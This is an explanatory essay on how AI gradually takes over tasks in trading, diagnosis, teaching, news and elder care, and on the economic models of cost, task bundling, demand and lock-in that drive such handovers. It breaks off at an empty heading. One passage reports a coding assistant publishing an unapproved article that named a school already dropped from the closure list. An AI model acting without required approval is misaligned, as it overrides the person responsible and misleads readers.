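# How AI systems gradually take over work in trading, diagnosis, teaching, news writing and elder care, and what drives the process

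## What it means for a machine to take over part of a job

Machines usually take over work one task at a time, and the people who used to do the task often stay on and do something else. Corporate bond trading is a recent example. To exchange a large holding of bonds, a fund's trader once had to telephone several dealers and haggle over the price, which could take days. Mark Clegg still works as the senior fixed-income trader at the fund manager Allspring Global Investments, but in early March 2026 he put a $600 million package of bonds through an electronic platform in less than an hour instead of telephoning dealers, as Treasury & Risk reported.

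Similar changes are under way, at very different speeds, in medical diagnosis, teaching, news writing and elder care. People discussing these changes often confuse four questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether anyone uses it for that task, whether fewer people have jobs as a result, and who makes the final decisions.

### Tasks, jobs and handovers

A task is one piece of work with a definable output, such as quoting a price. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that one employed person carries. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates the distinction with radiology, which is a job, and reading a scan, which is one of its tasks. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, also compare abnormalities with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, pass on the results and sign the report. Their signature is the sign-off,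 a person's formal approval of a result and the responsibility that goes with it. Sign-off can remain with a person after software takes over the rest of the job, so a doctor may still have to sign a report that software drafted entirely.

A handover is the point at which a machine routinely does a task that people used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, similarly defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Augmentation instead leaves the task with a person and makes that person faster or better at it.

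The line between augmentation and handover depends on how finely the work is divided. Reporters at Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, write their own stories, and AI then writes a short version of each, which the reporter and an editor check. This augments the reporter's job but hands over the task of writing summaries, though people still approve the result. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives rough timings from an editor there. A reporter takes three to five minutes to write a summary by hand, and anything from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the AI's version. The editor's check adds a minute or two, so at the slow end the two checks together can take about as long as writing the summary by hand.

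Parity means that a machine does a task at least as well as the people who usually do it, on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a program that finds as many cancers as a radiologist may also raise far more false alarms. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, says this was the recurring problem with the first such software of the early 2000s.

AI can match people at a task without taking it over. The company Vara attributes the long wait before AI could report a breast scan alone mostly to two problems rather than to the quality of the algorithms: performance can drift when a system meets new equipment or new patients, and European law requires continuing human oversight. Vara has an interest in this explanation because it sells a monitoring system that addresses both problems, but the general point does not depend on Vara's account. Economists often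 measure "exposure", the degree to which an occupation relies on abilities that AI is acquiring. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that these measures do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, assign it a particular task or dismiss anyone. Forecasts that skip these steps can go badly wrong, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's did in 2016 when he advised people to stop training radiologists.

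### Four measures of displacement

Writers use "displacement" for different things. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect that occurs when capital (machines and software) takes over tasks that labour used to perform. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses the word only for a net fall in demand for labour, after accounting for any productivity gains. If a hospital gives half its scan reading to software and then hires more doctors, that is displacement only in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense.

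A broader definition covers both by treating displacement as the loss of human tasks, hours, posts or authority to machines. It can be measured by the share of tasks people still do, the hours they work, the number of posts they hold, and whose decision is final.

An invented clinic shows how the four can change independently. Two radiologists together read 10,000 scans a year at 12 minutes each, or 2,000 hours, and a part-time typist spends 300 hours on their reports. A radiologist signs every report. The clinic then buys software that reads the simpler scans and types all the reports. Results come back faster, so local doctors send twice as many patients. Of the 20,000 scans, the software reads 12,000. The radiologists read the other 8,000, which are harder and take 18 minutes each, or 2,400 hours. They approve the software's reports in batches without opening the images, which takes almost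 no time. The clinic cuts the typist's job. A year later the health authority drops the signature requirement for scans that the software finds normal, which are all the scans it reads.

| Measure | Before | With the software | After the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scans that people read | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Human hours per year | 2,300 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Posts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of reports that a person signs | 100% | 100% | 40% |

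The software cut the human share of the reading by more than half, yet people worked longer in total. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the force behind this the productivity effect: automation makes output cheaper, and the extra demand creates work in the tasks that machines have not taken. The typist lost a post because the tasks left to a person can become too few or too scattered to sustain a dedicated role, as *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes. The change of rule then moved authority over 12,000 patients a year from doctors to a program, a shift that would not show up in counts of hours or posts. The signature had already become a formality before then, so the table overstates how much the radiologists were deciding.

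### The stages of a handover

Most handovers happen in stages. At first a person works alone. Then the machine assists, for example by marking a spot on an image or drafting a paragraph, and a person decides what to do with the result. At the third stage the machine handles routine cases by itself and people handle the exceptions. Next, people only monitor totals and alarms instead of single cases, and at the last stage they stop monitoring altogether.

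Engineers have used scales to describe how much of a task a machine does for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, and two of its labels are now common terms. With a "human in the loop", the system cannot complete any task until a person confirms it. With a "human out of the loop", it completes tasks without human intervention, even when errors or unexpected events occur.

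A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), ranks systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An observer can still watch what the system does. The point after that, when nobody watches, should be a separate stage, because people have no reason to take a task back if they don't see the errors.

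Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable system to get approval before each step or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. The stage an activity has reached is therefore poor evidence of how capable its machines are.

Software has taken over parts of breast screening in stages. By Vara's account, the software of the early 2000s marked regions of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the radiologist to inspect, and the next generation also rated how suspicious each finding was. Both assisted the radiologist. In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them, while every other examination still goes to at least one. The software also monitors each site and returns it to full human reading when warning signals move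 outside set limits. That safeguard depends on having enough radiologists who can still do the reading.

Each task has its own stage of automation, so even a small organisation can be at several stages at once. Reporter Nicholas De Leon runs Tucson Daily Brief, a local news site in Arizona. According to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), the site carries a food-permit listing made without any AI model, council reports that a model drafts and De Leon edits, and a morning roundup that goes out without anyone reading the finished version. A task can also become more automated by accident. De Leon said that his coding assistant once published an article about planned school closures before he had approved it, and that the article named a school the district had already taken off the list. He withdrew the story and now requires explicit approval before the assistant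 changes anything that readers can see.

### Where the five activities stand

Traders quote prices, look for someone to take the other side of a deal, and decide when to place an order and how to split it. Programs now handle much of the routine business, while people take the large or awkward orders and spend a growing part of their work on monitoring. A JPMorgan executive compared the bank's traders to "a pilot monitoring a highly automated aircraft", though people still carry out most of the biggest bond trades.

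In diagnosis, clinicians mostly use AI for advice, but a few products are allowed to do more. In 2018, US regulators authorised a program that reads retinal images without a clinician, and Vara's certificate now allows something similar for part of breast screening. However, The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) notes that adoption follows national guidelines and that no screening programme has to use the product.

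Teachers plan lessons, explain, set and mark work, keep order, and notice when a pupil doesn't understand. AI drafts materials for them and answers pupils' questions, which puts most of teaching at the advising stage. Practice software that sets and marks exercises by itself is one stage further along, but the teacher remains responsible for the class.

Of the five fields, news writing varies most in how much of the job machines have taken over. Reporters find information, check it and write it up, and editors choose and approve stories. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests headlines and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a journalist checks the suggestions. At the other extreme, RuntimeWire, an American outlet founded in May 2026, turned a conference transcript into a published story in about six minutes. It is one of several cases described in *AI-native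 newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The amount of human review varies among such outlets.

Care workers wash, dress, feed and lift people, keep them company, give them their medicines and watch for falls. Workers do nearly all of the physical work, sometimes with mechanical help. Machines have taken over more of the watching than of any other task, since sensors can raise an alarm and leave staff to respond.

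### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show that an outcome is possible under a set of assumptions, and what that outcome depends on. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, for example, automation can raise productivity and still reduce the demand for labour, especially where wages were low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. Finding out whether this has happened in a given trade requires data. The model also assumes that firms use machines for every task machines can take over, so it does not address the gap between what a machine can do and what people use it for.

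Randomised trials assign people to a treatment or comparison group by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. The main study behind Vara's certification was not randomised. Its radiologists chose whether to use the AI, as The Next Web pointed out, so the scans read with AI may have differed from the others to begin with. The study also tested AI as a support for human readers, whereas regulators approved a different arrangement. Even a well-run trial covers one arrangement for a limited time, and few last long enough to show what happens to jobs.

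When researchers cannot assign people to groups at random, a natural experiment sometimes works nearly as well. Researchers find a new rule or technical change that affected some shares, schools or nursing homes but not others, and compare the two groups. The result is valid only if both groups would have developed similarly without the change.

Counts of output, such as the number of news articles with machine-written text, measure use directly and on a large scale. But their accuracy depends on how reliably someone can recognise such text, and they don't show whether anyone lost working hours as a result. Employment statistics do count jobs, but they reflect many causes besides AI. An ageing population, for example, needs more radiologists whatever the software can do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence on AI's present effects inconclusive and calls claims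 of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

Surveys can collect facts that no register holds, such as an employer's reasons for buying a system, but the answers are often guesses. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 office workers which found, from their own reports, that nearly 40% of the time AI saved was spent redoing its work. Case reports describe in detail how a handover works in one place, but they cannot show how common it is. The timings from Bergens Tidende, for example, are one editor's estimates, and the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre.

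### Two questions

Economists usually explain the handover of tasks to machines by cost. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out this account, in which a firm compares the price of doing each task with labour and with capital, and chooses the cheaper. Staff shortages, the speed of competitors and the rules on sign-off may also encourage a handover or hold it back. Even when people could do a task more cheaply or better than the machine, it may not return to them if those who knew how to do it have left, or if everything around the task has adapted to the machine.

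## Economic models of when a task passes from people to machines

In the task model, a firm assigns each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo gave the model its current form.

### The cost condition

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation: Theory, Evidence, and Outlook*, expresses this choice in symbols. In slightly simplified form, let w be the hourly wage and a the number of units of a task that a worker completes in an hour, so that labour costs w/a per unit. Let q be the amount of equipment or software that a dollar buys, and b the number of units that each piece of it completes, so that a machine costs 1/(bq) per unit. The machine gets the task when

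1/(bq) < w/a

A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten orders an hour costs $3 an order, so a program that can process an order for $2 takes over the task. Before such a program exists, the machine's productivity at the task, q, is zero and its cost is infinite, so people keep the task however high their wage. Restrepo represents a new automation technology as a jump in q from zero to some positive number.

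The condition treats the machine's work and the worker's as interchangeable. Restrepo defends this for narrow tasks such as welding car parts, but it fits medicine and news less well, where people and software make different mistakes and someone may have to check the result. A wider version of the condition includes both costs. The machine gets the task when

m + v + (e₁ × L₁) < h + (e₂ × L₂)

On the left, m is the machine's cost per unit, v is the cost of checking its work, e₁ is the share of results still wrong after any check, and L₁ is the average loss from an error. On the right, h is the wage cost per unit (the earlier w/a), and e₂ and L₂ are the error rate and average loss when a person does the task.

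An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. A radiologist costs a clinic $180 an hour and reads ten routine scans an hour, or $18 a scan. The radiologist misses something important in 0.2% of scans, and each miss costs the clinic $5,000 on average, which adds $10 a scan. Software costs $2 a scan and misses something important in 0.4% of scans. A radiologist can spend three minutes checking each software result, which costs $9 and catches half of the software's misses. The first row of the table gives the resulting cost per scan, and each later row changes one assumption.

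| Change from the starting figures | Term affected | Radiologist alone | Software, checked | Software, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $28.00 | $21.00 | $22.00 |
| Capability: software misses 0.3% instead of 0.4% | e₁ | $28.00 | $18.50 | $17.00 |
| Computing: the software's price halves | m | $28.00 | $20.00 | $21.00 |
| Tax break: takes 25% off the software's price | m | $28.00 | $20.50 | $21.50 |
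| Labour shortage or ageing population: wages rise 20% | h and v | $31.60 | $22.80 | $22.00 |
| Liability: each software miss costs $10,000 | L₁ | $28.00 | $31.00 | $42.00 |
| Licensing: a radiologist must spend the full six minutes | v | $28.00 | $30.00 | not allowed |
| Taste: patients pay $8 less if software reads the scan | revenue | $28.00 | $29.00 | $30.00 |

### What moves each term

At the starting figures, the clinic does best by having a radiologist check the software, because the check costs $9 and prevents $10 of losses. Once the software improves, the check prevents only $7.50 of losses, and the clinic would save money by dropping it. Better software can therefore eliminate the task of checking as well as the task of reading scans.

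Higher wages have a similar effect, because the person who checks also has to be paid. Staff shortages push wages up, and an ageing population worsens the shortages by increasing the need for scans and care while reducing the share of people of working age. Where a post stays vacant, the alternative to a machine may be a long wait or no service at all, and payroll figures don't include that harm. Imas says in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that there is now plenty of evidence that firms are more likely to automate when labour becomes more expensive.

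The price of computing and the tax treatment of equipment both change m, but m is so small in this example that neither affects the clinic's choice. They matter more for expensive machines, such as a robot that lifts nursing-home residents. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, suggest taxing capital and ending the tax deduction for interest. They expect the higher cost of capital to turn innovation away from saving labour.

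Liability and licensing can stop a handover even when the software is nearly free. If courts award more for a machine's mistake than for a doctor's, or if a rule requires a person to read each scan in full anyway, the clinic is better off without the software. Customers' preferences also affect the decision, through revenue. *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, cites an experiment in which the premium people paid for an exclusive good fell by half when a machine had made it. That result concerns scarce goods and may not apply to scans or market reports.

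Firms also have motives other than cost in the narrow sense. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* lists handovers made because a machine can do something new or because the work is dangerous, as well as reversals after quality falls too far. The wider condition can cover all of these. For example, a care worker's back injury is a cost of lifting residents by hand. But a firm only counts the losses it bears. If a patient never learns that the software missed a tumour, the clinic may pay nothing for the error.

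### Why neighbouring tasks matter

Comparing costs one task at a time can give the wrong answer when the tasks form a sequence. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a series of steps in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a "chain".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report takes three steps, which a person can do for $8, $3 and $8. Software does any step for $1, but someone must spend $4 checking its work before a person takes over or the report is finished. A person is cheaper for the middle step alone, at $3 against $5. If software does the two outer steps and a person does the middle one, the report costs $13, because the software's work is checked twice. If software does all three steps and someone checks only the final result, the report costs $7, so the middle step goes to software even though a person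 is cheaper for that step alone.

Demirer and colleagues found that existing patterns of AI use fit this account, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps on either side. Similar steps are often next to each other, which could produce the same pattern, so the finding supports the theory without proving it. Under this theory, a newsroom whose software already gathers data and formats articles has more reason to let it write the text in between.

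### "So-so" automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine a "so-so" technology if it is only slightly cheaper than the labour it replaces. Suppose a task costs $10 with labour, and one machine can do it for $9.50 and another for $2. Both machines remove the same amount of human work, but the first saves the firm 50 cents a task and the second saves $8. Lower costs create demand for labour elsewhere, so the first machine does far less to make up for the work it removes.

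Tax breaks can encourage firms to buy machines that cost more than the workers they replace. If a worker costs $10 a task and a machine costs $10.50, a tax break that reduces the machine's cost to $9.50 saves the firm 50 cents, while the task costs the economy 50 cents more. Something similar happens when automation shifts a burden onto customers. A firm that automates its customer support pays less, but callers spend longer getting an answer. Korinek and Stiglitz note that productivity figures miss the decline in service.

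According to Restrepo, the savings are large when the machine is highly productive and the skills it replaces are scarce. By that reasoning, a device that does some of a low-paid care worker's work is more likely to bring only small savings than software that reads scans in place of a radiologist. Care homes that cannot recruit anyone are an exception, because the machine may provide care that residents would otherwise go without.

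### Why a job can outlast its tasks

Even a machine that matches people at a task and passes the cost test may not eliminate the job, because employers hire people for whole jobs. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks that can be separated at a cost. If the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one task and the person keeps the other, and employment or pay falls unless demand for the product grows enough. In a strong bundle, where separation costs more, the person keeps doing both tasks with help from AI.

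The same economists develop the idea in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), and Garicano's essay for Silicon Continent explains what keeps a bundle of tasks together. One factor is that work can be unpredictable, since a customer's simple question may turn into a delicate complaint. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm said that constantly switching between AI and human staff would cost too much to coordinate. Tasks also belong together when doing one improves the other. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. Banks, regulators and clients also want someone they can hold responsible for a failure, and it is hard to tell whose work caused it when software drafts a document and a person signs it.

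Garicano's main examples are travel agents and accountants. Booking a flight was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. The remaining agents moved into expensive, customised trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. In a 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that accountants had a 94% chance of being automated, yet about 1.6 million accountants and auditors work in the United States. Official projections show further growth for them and a decline for bookkeeping clerks.

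These cases fit the theory, but Garicano picked them after the outcomes were known. Forecasting with it would require a way to measure in advance how strongly a job's tasks are bundled, which can vary within an occupation. Radiologists, for example, usually read screening mammograms in batches without meeting the women, so that work is easier to separate from the rest of the job than diagnosing a patient with symptoms.

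A strong bundle may also protect only the senior worker. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theoretical paper on how firms decide which tasks make up a job, the senior job can survive while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears. For instance, an editor who uses AI to write first drafts keeps a complete job but may no longer need a junior reporter.

### When the remaining tasks gain value

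In some jobs, automating one task makes the person's other work more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which every task must go well for the result to be worth anything. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In their model, as Imas explains it, output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A worker with T hours and productivity p divides the time equally among n tasks, so output is

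(pT/n)ⁿ

If the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes

θᵏ × (pT/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day, the worker first spends two hours on each task. When software takes over one, the worker can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. That is a third more time, and it raises their quality by a third. Together these improvements multiply output by (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Before counting the cost of the software, the firm would therefore gain even if the software did its task only half as well as the worker had.

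This "focus effect" can raise wages, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude from it that exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. But the size of the effect depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time spent. A radiologist who spends a third longer on each difficult scan may find hardly any more cancers, which would eliminate most of the gain.

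The protection also does not last if machines keep taking over tasks. Imas gives the example of a firm that could invest $10 million to automate one task. The firm must keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if the task is the last one in the job. Imas therefore thinks truck drivers, who mostly drive, are at greater risk than management consultants, who do many different things. Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. A worker's pay could thus rise for years as software takes over more of the job, and then the job could suddenly disappear.

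### Whether the easy or the expert tasks go

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automation's effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it removes. Their main example is two clerical occupations that computers changed over about four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them the harder problems. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, and wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock-keeping systems took over the difficult tracking and pricing, leaving mostly counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

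In the ordinary task model, a loss of tasks reduces demand for workers, which lowers both wages and employment. Autor and Thompson add an effect on the supply of workers. Removing easy tasks raises the entry requirements and shrinks the pool of qualified people, while removing expert tasks does the opposite. Both effects can occur in the same occupation.

To test this, they studied 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. Wages rose by about 18% when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation. The measure is indirect, since a task such as comforting a confused nursing home resident can require great skill but have a plain description. The data also predate today's AI systems, which have taken on much more expert work than office software did.

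The effect could differ in direction even within one profession. If software reads the clearly normal scans, radiologists are left with harder work that fewer people can do. If it reads the difficult scans better than radiologists can, and leaves people to position patients and explain results, a hospital could hire staff with less training and pay them less.

### Cheaper services and the demand for workers

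Employment also depends on how much more of a service people buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that software reduces the labour needed per unit by 40% and that the price falls by 20%. This would happen if wages made up half of all costs, the software cost almost nothing, and competition forced the firm to pass on the whole saving. With elasticity ε, employment afterwards, as a share of what it was before, is

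0.6 × 0.8⁻ᵋ

With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 40%, which isn't enough to make up for the labour saved, so employment falls by about 16%. With an elasticity of 3, sales almost double and employment rises by about 17%. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 2.3.

Imas gives a simpler rule, that employment grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. This holds only when the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit. Prices usually fall by less, because firms also pay for buildings, materials and the machines themselves, and may keep some of the saving as profit. Demand then has to respond much more strongly to price to protect jobs.

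In medicine, teaching and elder care, the person who uses the service often doesn't pay its full price, and public budgets or insurers determine how much of it people get. A hospital with a waiting list can fill extra capacity without lowering its price. Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres in the United States have had backlogs of more than a month. Software that reads scans faster may lead these places to do more scans for a while, but the extra demand from the backlog ends once it is cleared.

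### If machines can also do the new work

All these ways of preserving employment assume that people remain better or cheaper than machines at some of the work. Korinek and Stiglitz question that assumption. Mechanising physical labour, and later data processing, left large areas of work that only humans could do, but AI may not if it comes close to general human intelligence. Firms could then also give machines the work that extra demand creates.

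Korinek and Stiglitz model machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour. Each additional unit of machine labour lowers wages, and what workers lose goes to the owners of capital or other resources that labour works with. In the long run, firms can produce as much machine labour as they like, and the gains go to the owners of whatever remains scarce. They don't think workers must end up poorer, since governments could tax and redistribute those gains.

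In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), whether wages hold up under automation depends on how many very complex tasks there are. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do all human work. If task complexity has an upper limit, automation eventually reaches it, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last task is automated. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can keep growing.

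Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less drastic result for wages. Even when computers could do all valuable work, people might keep some tasks that growth doesn't depend on. Under the cost condition, no firm would pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs, so their pay would approach the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Labour's share of total income would approach zero, and whether people earned a decent living would depend on how expensive computing was.

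The more hopeful view relies on new tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), machines take over everything only if capital is cheap enough relative to wages. Otherwise the process corrects itself, because automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. Autor and Thompson point to occupations such as web designer and data scientist, which official US statistics did not list until recent decades, but concede that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different workers from those who lost out.

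The history of new occupations does not settle the dispute, because past machines could not learn the new work themselves. Current AI systems can learn much of it when it consists of text, code or images. Korinek and Stiglitz's objection is therefore strongest for trading and news writing, where nearly all the tasks are done on a computer, and weakest for elder care, at least until robots can wash and dress people safely and cheaply.

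### What the models can establish

In these models, the numbers worth measuring for a given task are the wage, the cost of checking, the error rates and the losses from errors. For an occupation, they include the elasticity of demand and the cost of separating its tasks. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* uses several of them to classify occupations by technical exposure, the need for a human, and elasticity. The European version of the framework cautions that the categories are not forecasts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs.

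The dates in these models are often assumptions rather than results. Korinek and Suh took the timing of their two scenarios for full automation, within five years and within 20, from an estimate Hinton gave in 2023. Predictions of unemployment also depend on assumptions. The AI company Anthropic built a set of economic scenarios on the standard task model and added obstacles that make it harder for displaced office workers to move into other occupations. These obstacles are what can cause lasting unemployment in the model, and their real size is uncertain.

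The models also help interpret data. Restrepo shows that a firm that automates can be expected to grow and hire more than its competitors, because its lower costs attract customers. This growth does not show whether total employment is rising or falling, since the competitors may be shrinking. He reviews the evidence and finds broad support for the displacement effect, but much of that evidence comes from industrial robots, and he calls for better measures of automation.

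The basic model also assumes that firms know their costs and can switch freely between people and machines. In practice, firms often have to guess the error rates, and competition may push them to automate before they know the actual rates. If the software turns out worse than expected, the cost condition favours people again, but the model omits the cost of rehiring and retraining them.

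## Theories of why a handover is hard to reverse

If switching costs money in both directions, a firm's choice between people and machines depends on its history as well as current prices. This can lead to lock-in, where going back costs more than staying, even if the earlier arrangement was as good or better.

### The cost of switching

Suppose a hospital must spend 100 to hand a task over to software, including installation and severance pay. Giving the task back to people would cost 300, because the hospital would have to recruit and train staff and rebuild their routines. The hospital discounts future money at 10% a year, so a permanent yearly saving of x is worth x/0.10, or 10x, today.

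Suppose a handover costs 100 and going back costs 300. Over ten years, the handover saves money if the software saves more than 10 a year, but going back saves money only if people would save more than 30 a year.

| Cheaper option, per year | Hospital that still uses people | Hospital that already uses software |
|---|---|---|
| Software, by more than 10 | Hands over | Keeps the software |
| Software by less than 10, or people by less than 30 | Keeps people | Keeps the software |
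| People, by more than 30 | Keeps people | Brings people back |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on history. For example, people might now cost 20 a year less than software at two identical hospitals. Some years ago, a staff shortage at one of them raised wages so much that software was 15 a year cheaper. That hospital expected the shortage to last and handed the task to software. The other had no shortage and kept its staff. Both now face the same prices and neither would gain by switching, even though the first pays 20 a year more for the same work.

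Uncertainty makes going back harder still. Suppose there is an even chance that better software will eliminate the savings from using people after one year. Rebuilding the staff now costs 300. If the hospital waits a year, it spends the 300 only if the savings have lasted, so the expected cost is about 136 in today's money. Waiting also means losing a year's savings, so rebuilding now is better only if using people would save more than 180 a year. Managers who expect software to keep improving may therefore keep a poor system for a long time. The same caution can delay the original handover, because a hospital that might regret it will want to save more than 10 a year before it commits.

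Some handovers are easy to reverse. Bergens Tidende could go back to writing summaries by hand tomorrow, because its reporters still write the stories. Theories of lock-in are attempts to explain what makes going back harder or less rewarding.

### Competition that punishes whoever keeps people

A firm that keeps people when machines are cheaper has to charge more than its rivals or earn less. Its managers may prefer the old arrangement and still give it up to stay in business. In trading, firms compete on speed as well.

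*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a less obvious problem that arises because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings in wages, but those workers then spend less, which affects every firm in the market. The table applies the paper's formula to two firms, A and B, with invented numbers. Each firm earns 10 if both keep their staff. Automating saves a firm 6 but reduces total spending by 8, and each firm bears half of that loss.

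| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **A automates** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep their staff or automate. If both keep their staff, each earns a profit of 10. But whatever one firm does, the other earns 2 more by automating, so both automate and each earns 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It also discourages either firm from going back, because a firm that rehires alone sees its profit fall from 8 to 6.

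An informal agreement to keep staff would not last, since each firm would gain by breaking it. A universal basic income wouldn't change the firms' choice in this model, because it adds the same amount to every profit in the table. Nor would a tax on profits, which takes the same share of each. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation, equal to the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating. In this example the tax would be 4, so a firm that automated alone would earn 8, less than the 10 it earns by keeping its staff.

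The dilemma arises only if the saving is larger than the firm's own share of the lost spending but smaller than the total loss. That is unlikely when only one occupation is automated. Radiologists spend hardly any of their pay on scans, so a hospital that dismisses them loses almost no revenue. The dilemma is more plausible if many industries automate at once and the people they lay off can't find jobs with similar pay.

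With less extreme numbers, some automation benefits all the firms. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay. Firms that cooperated would still automate, but only half as much as firms in a highly competitive market. The basic model fixes each firm's output, which rules out the extra sales that lower prices can bring. The paper says that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to test the theory.

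### Surroundings built for machines

At first a firm usually fits a machine into a workplace designed for people. Later it may be cheaper to redesign the workplace around the machine. The firm stores its records in formats that suit the software, gets rid of desks and phone lines, and signs contracts with suppliers whose systems connect to its own. These changes make the machine more productive and would make a returning worker less productive.

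Going back is even harder if other organisations have adopted the same standard. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled a dispute between rival gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others. Such an outcome can depend on a single political event rather than technical merit. Afterwards, a railway that chose another gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours' tracks. A bond dealer who took orders only by telephone would be similarly cut off from the funds if they had all moved to electronic platforms.

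Neighbouring tasks can have this effect within a single firm. In the earlier example of a three-step report, giving only the middle step back to a person would raise the cost from $7 to $13, because the software's work would need a second check.

However, some machines need few changes to their surroundings. Software that reads the same images as a radiologist leaves the scanners and screens in place, so the hospital can go back to human readings as long as it still has radiologists.

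### The end of recruitment and training

A hospital can lose the ability to take work back from AI even if it dismisses no one. Suppose it has 30 radiologists and one retires each year. Training a replacement takes five years, so the hospital normally has five trainees. After handing most of the scan reading to AI, it stops recruiting. Ten years later it has 20 experienced radiologists, and nothing seems wrong.

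If the hospital then decides to restore the department, another five radiologists will retire before the first new trainees qualify. The hospital has to train 15 people at once while its staff shrinks from 20 to 15, so each radiologist has about five times as many trainees as before. Going back was probably easy just after the handover, but it has become harder every year since. Errors that take years to appear, such as missed tumours, are therefore especially hard to correct.

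The hospital could keep training radiologists as insurance, or hire them from other hospitals. But hiring works only if other hospitals have kept training them, and each hospital has an incentive to leave that expense to the others, because the doctors it trains can take jobs elsewhere.

"Anticipatory disinvestment" can start before any handover, when people stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over. Suppose training costs a student 100 in fees and lost earnings, and the career is worth 150. A student who sees a 40% chance that software will take the job before they qualify would value the career at 0.6 × 150 = 90, which is less than the training costs, and so choose something else. If enough students do this, staff become scarce, wages rise, and the software becomes the cheaper option even though it hasn't improved. Jedlička gives the classic example of such a self-fulfilling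 belief, a bank that fails because its customers panic and withdraw their money.

The shortage also works against the handover, because higher pay attracts students. In this example, training is worthwhile again once the career becomes about 11% more valuable. But if training takes many years, firms may buy the software before the new students qualify. Radiologists were still needed after Hinton's 2016 advice, which shows that a famous forecast isn't enough to start the process by itself.

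### New interests and new expectations

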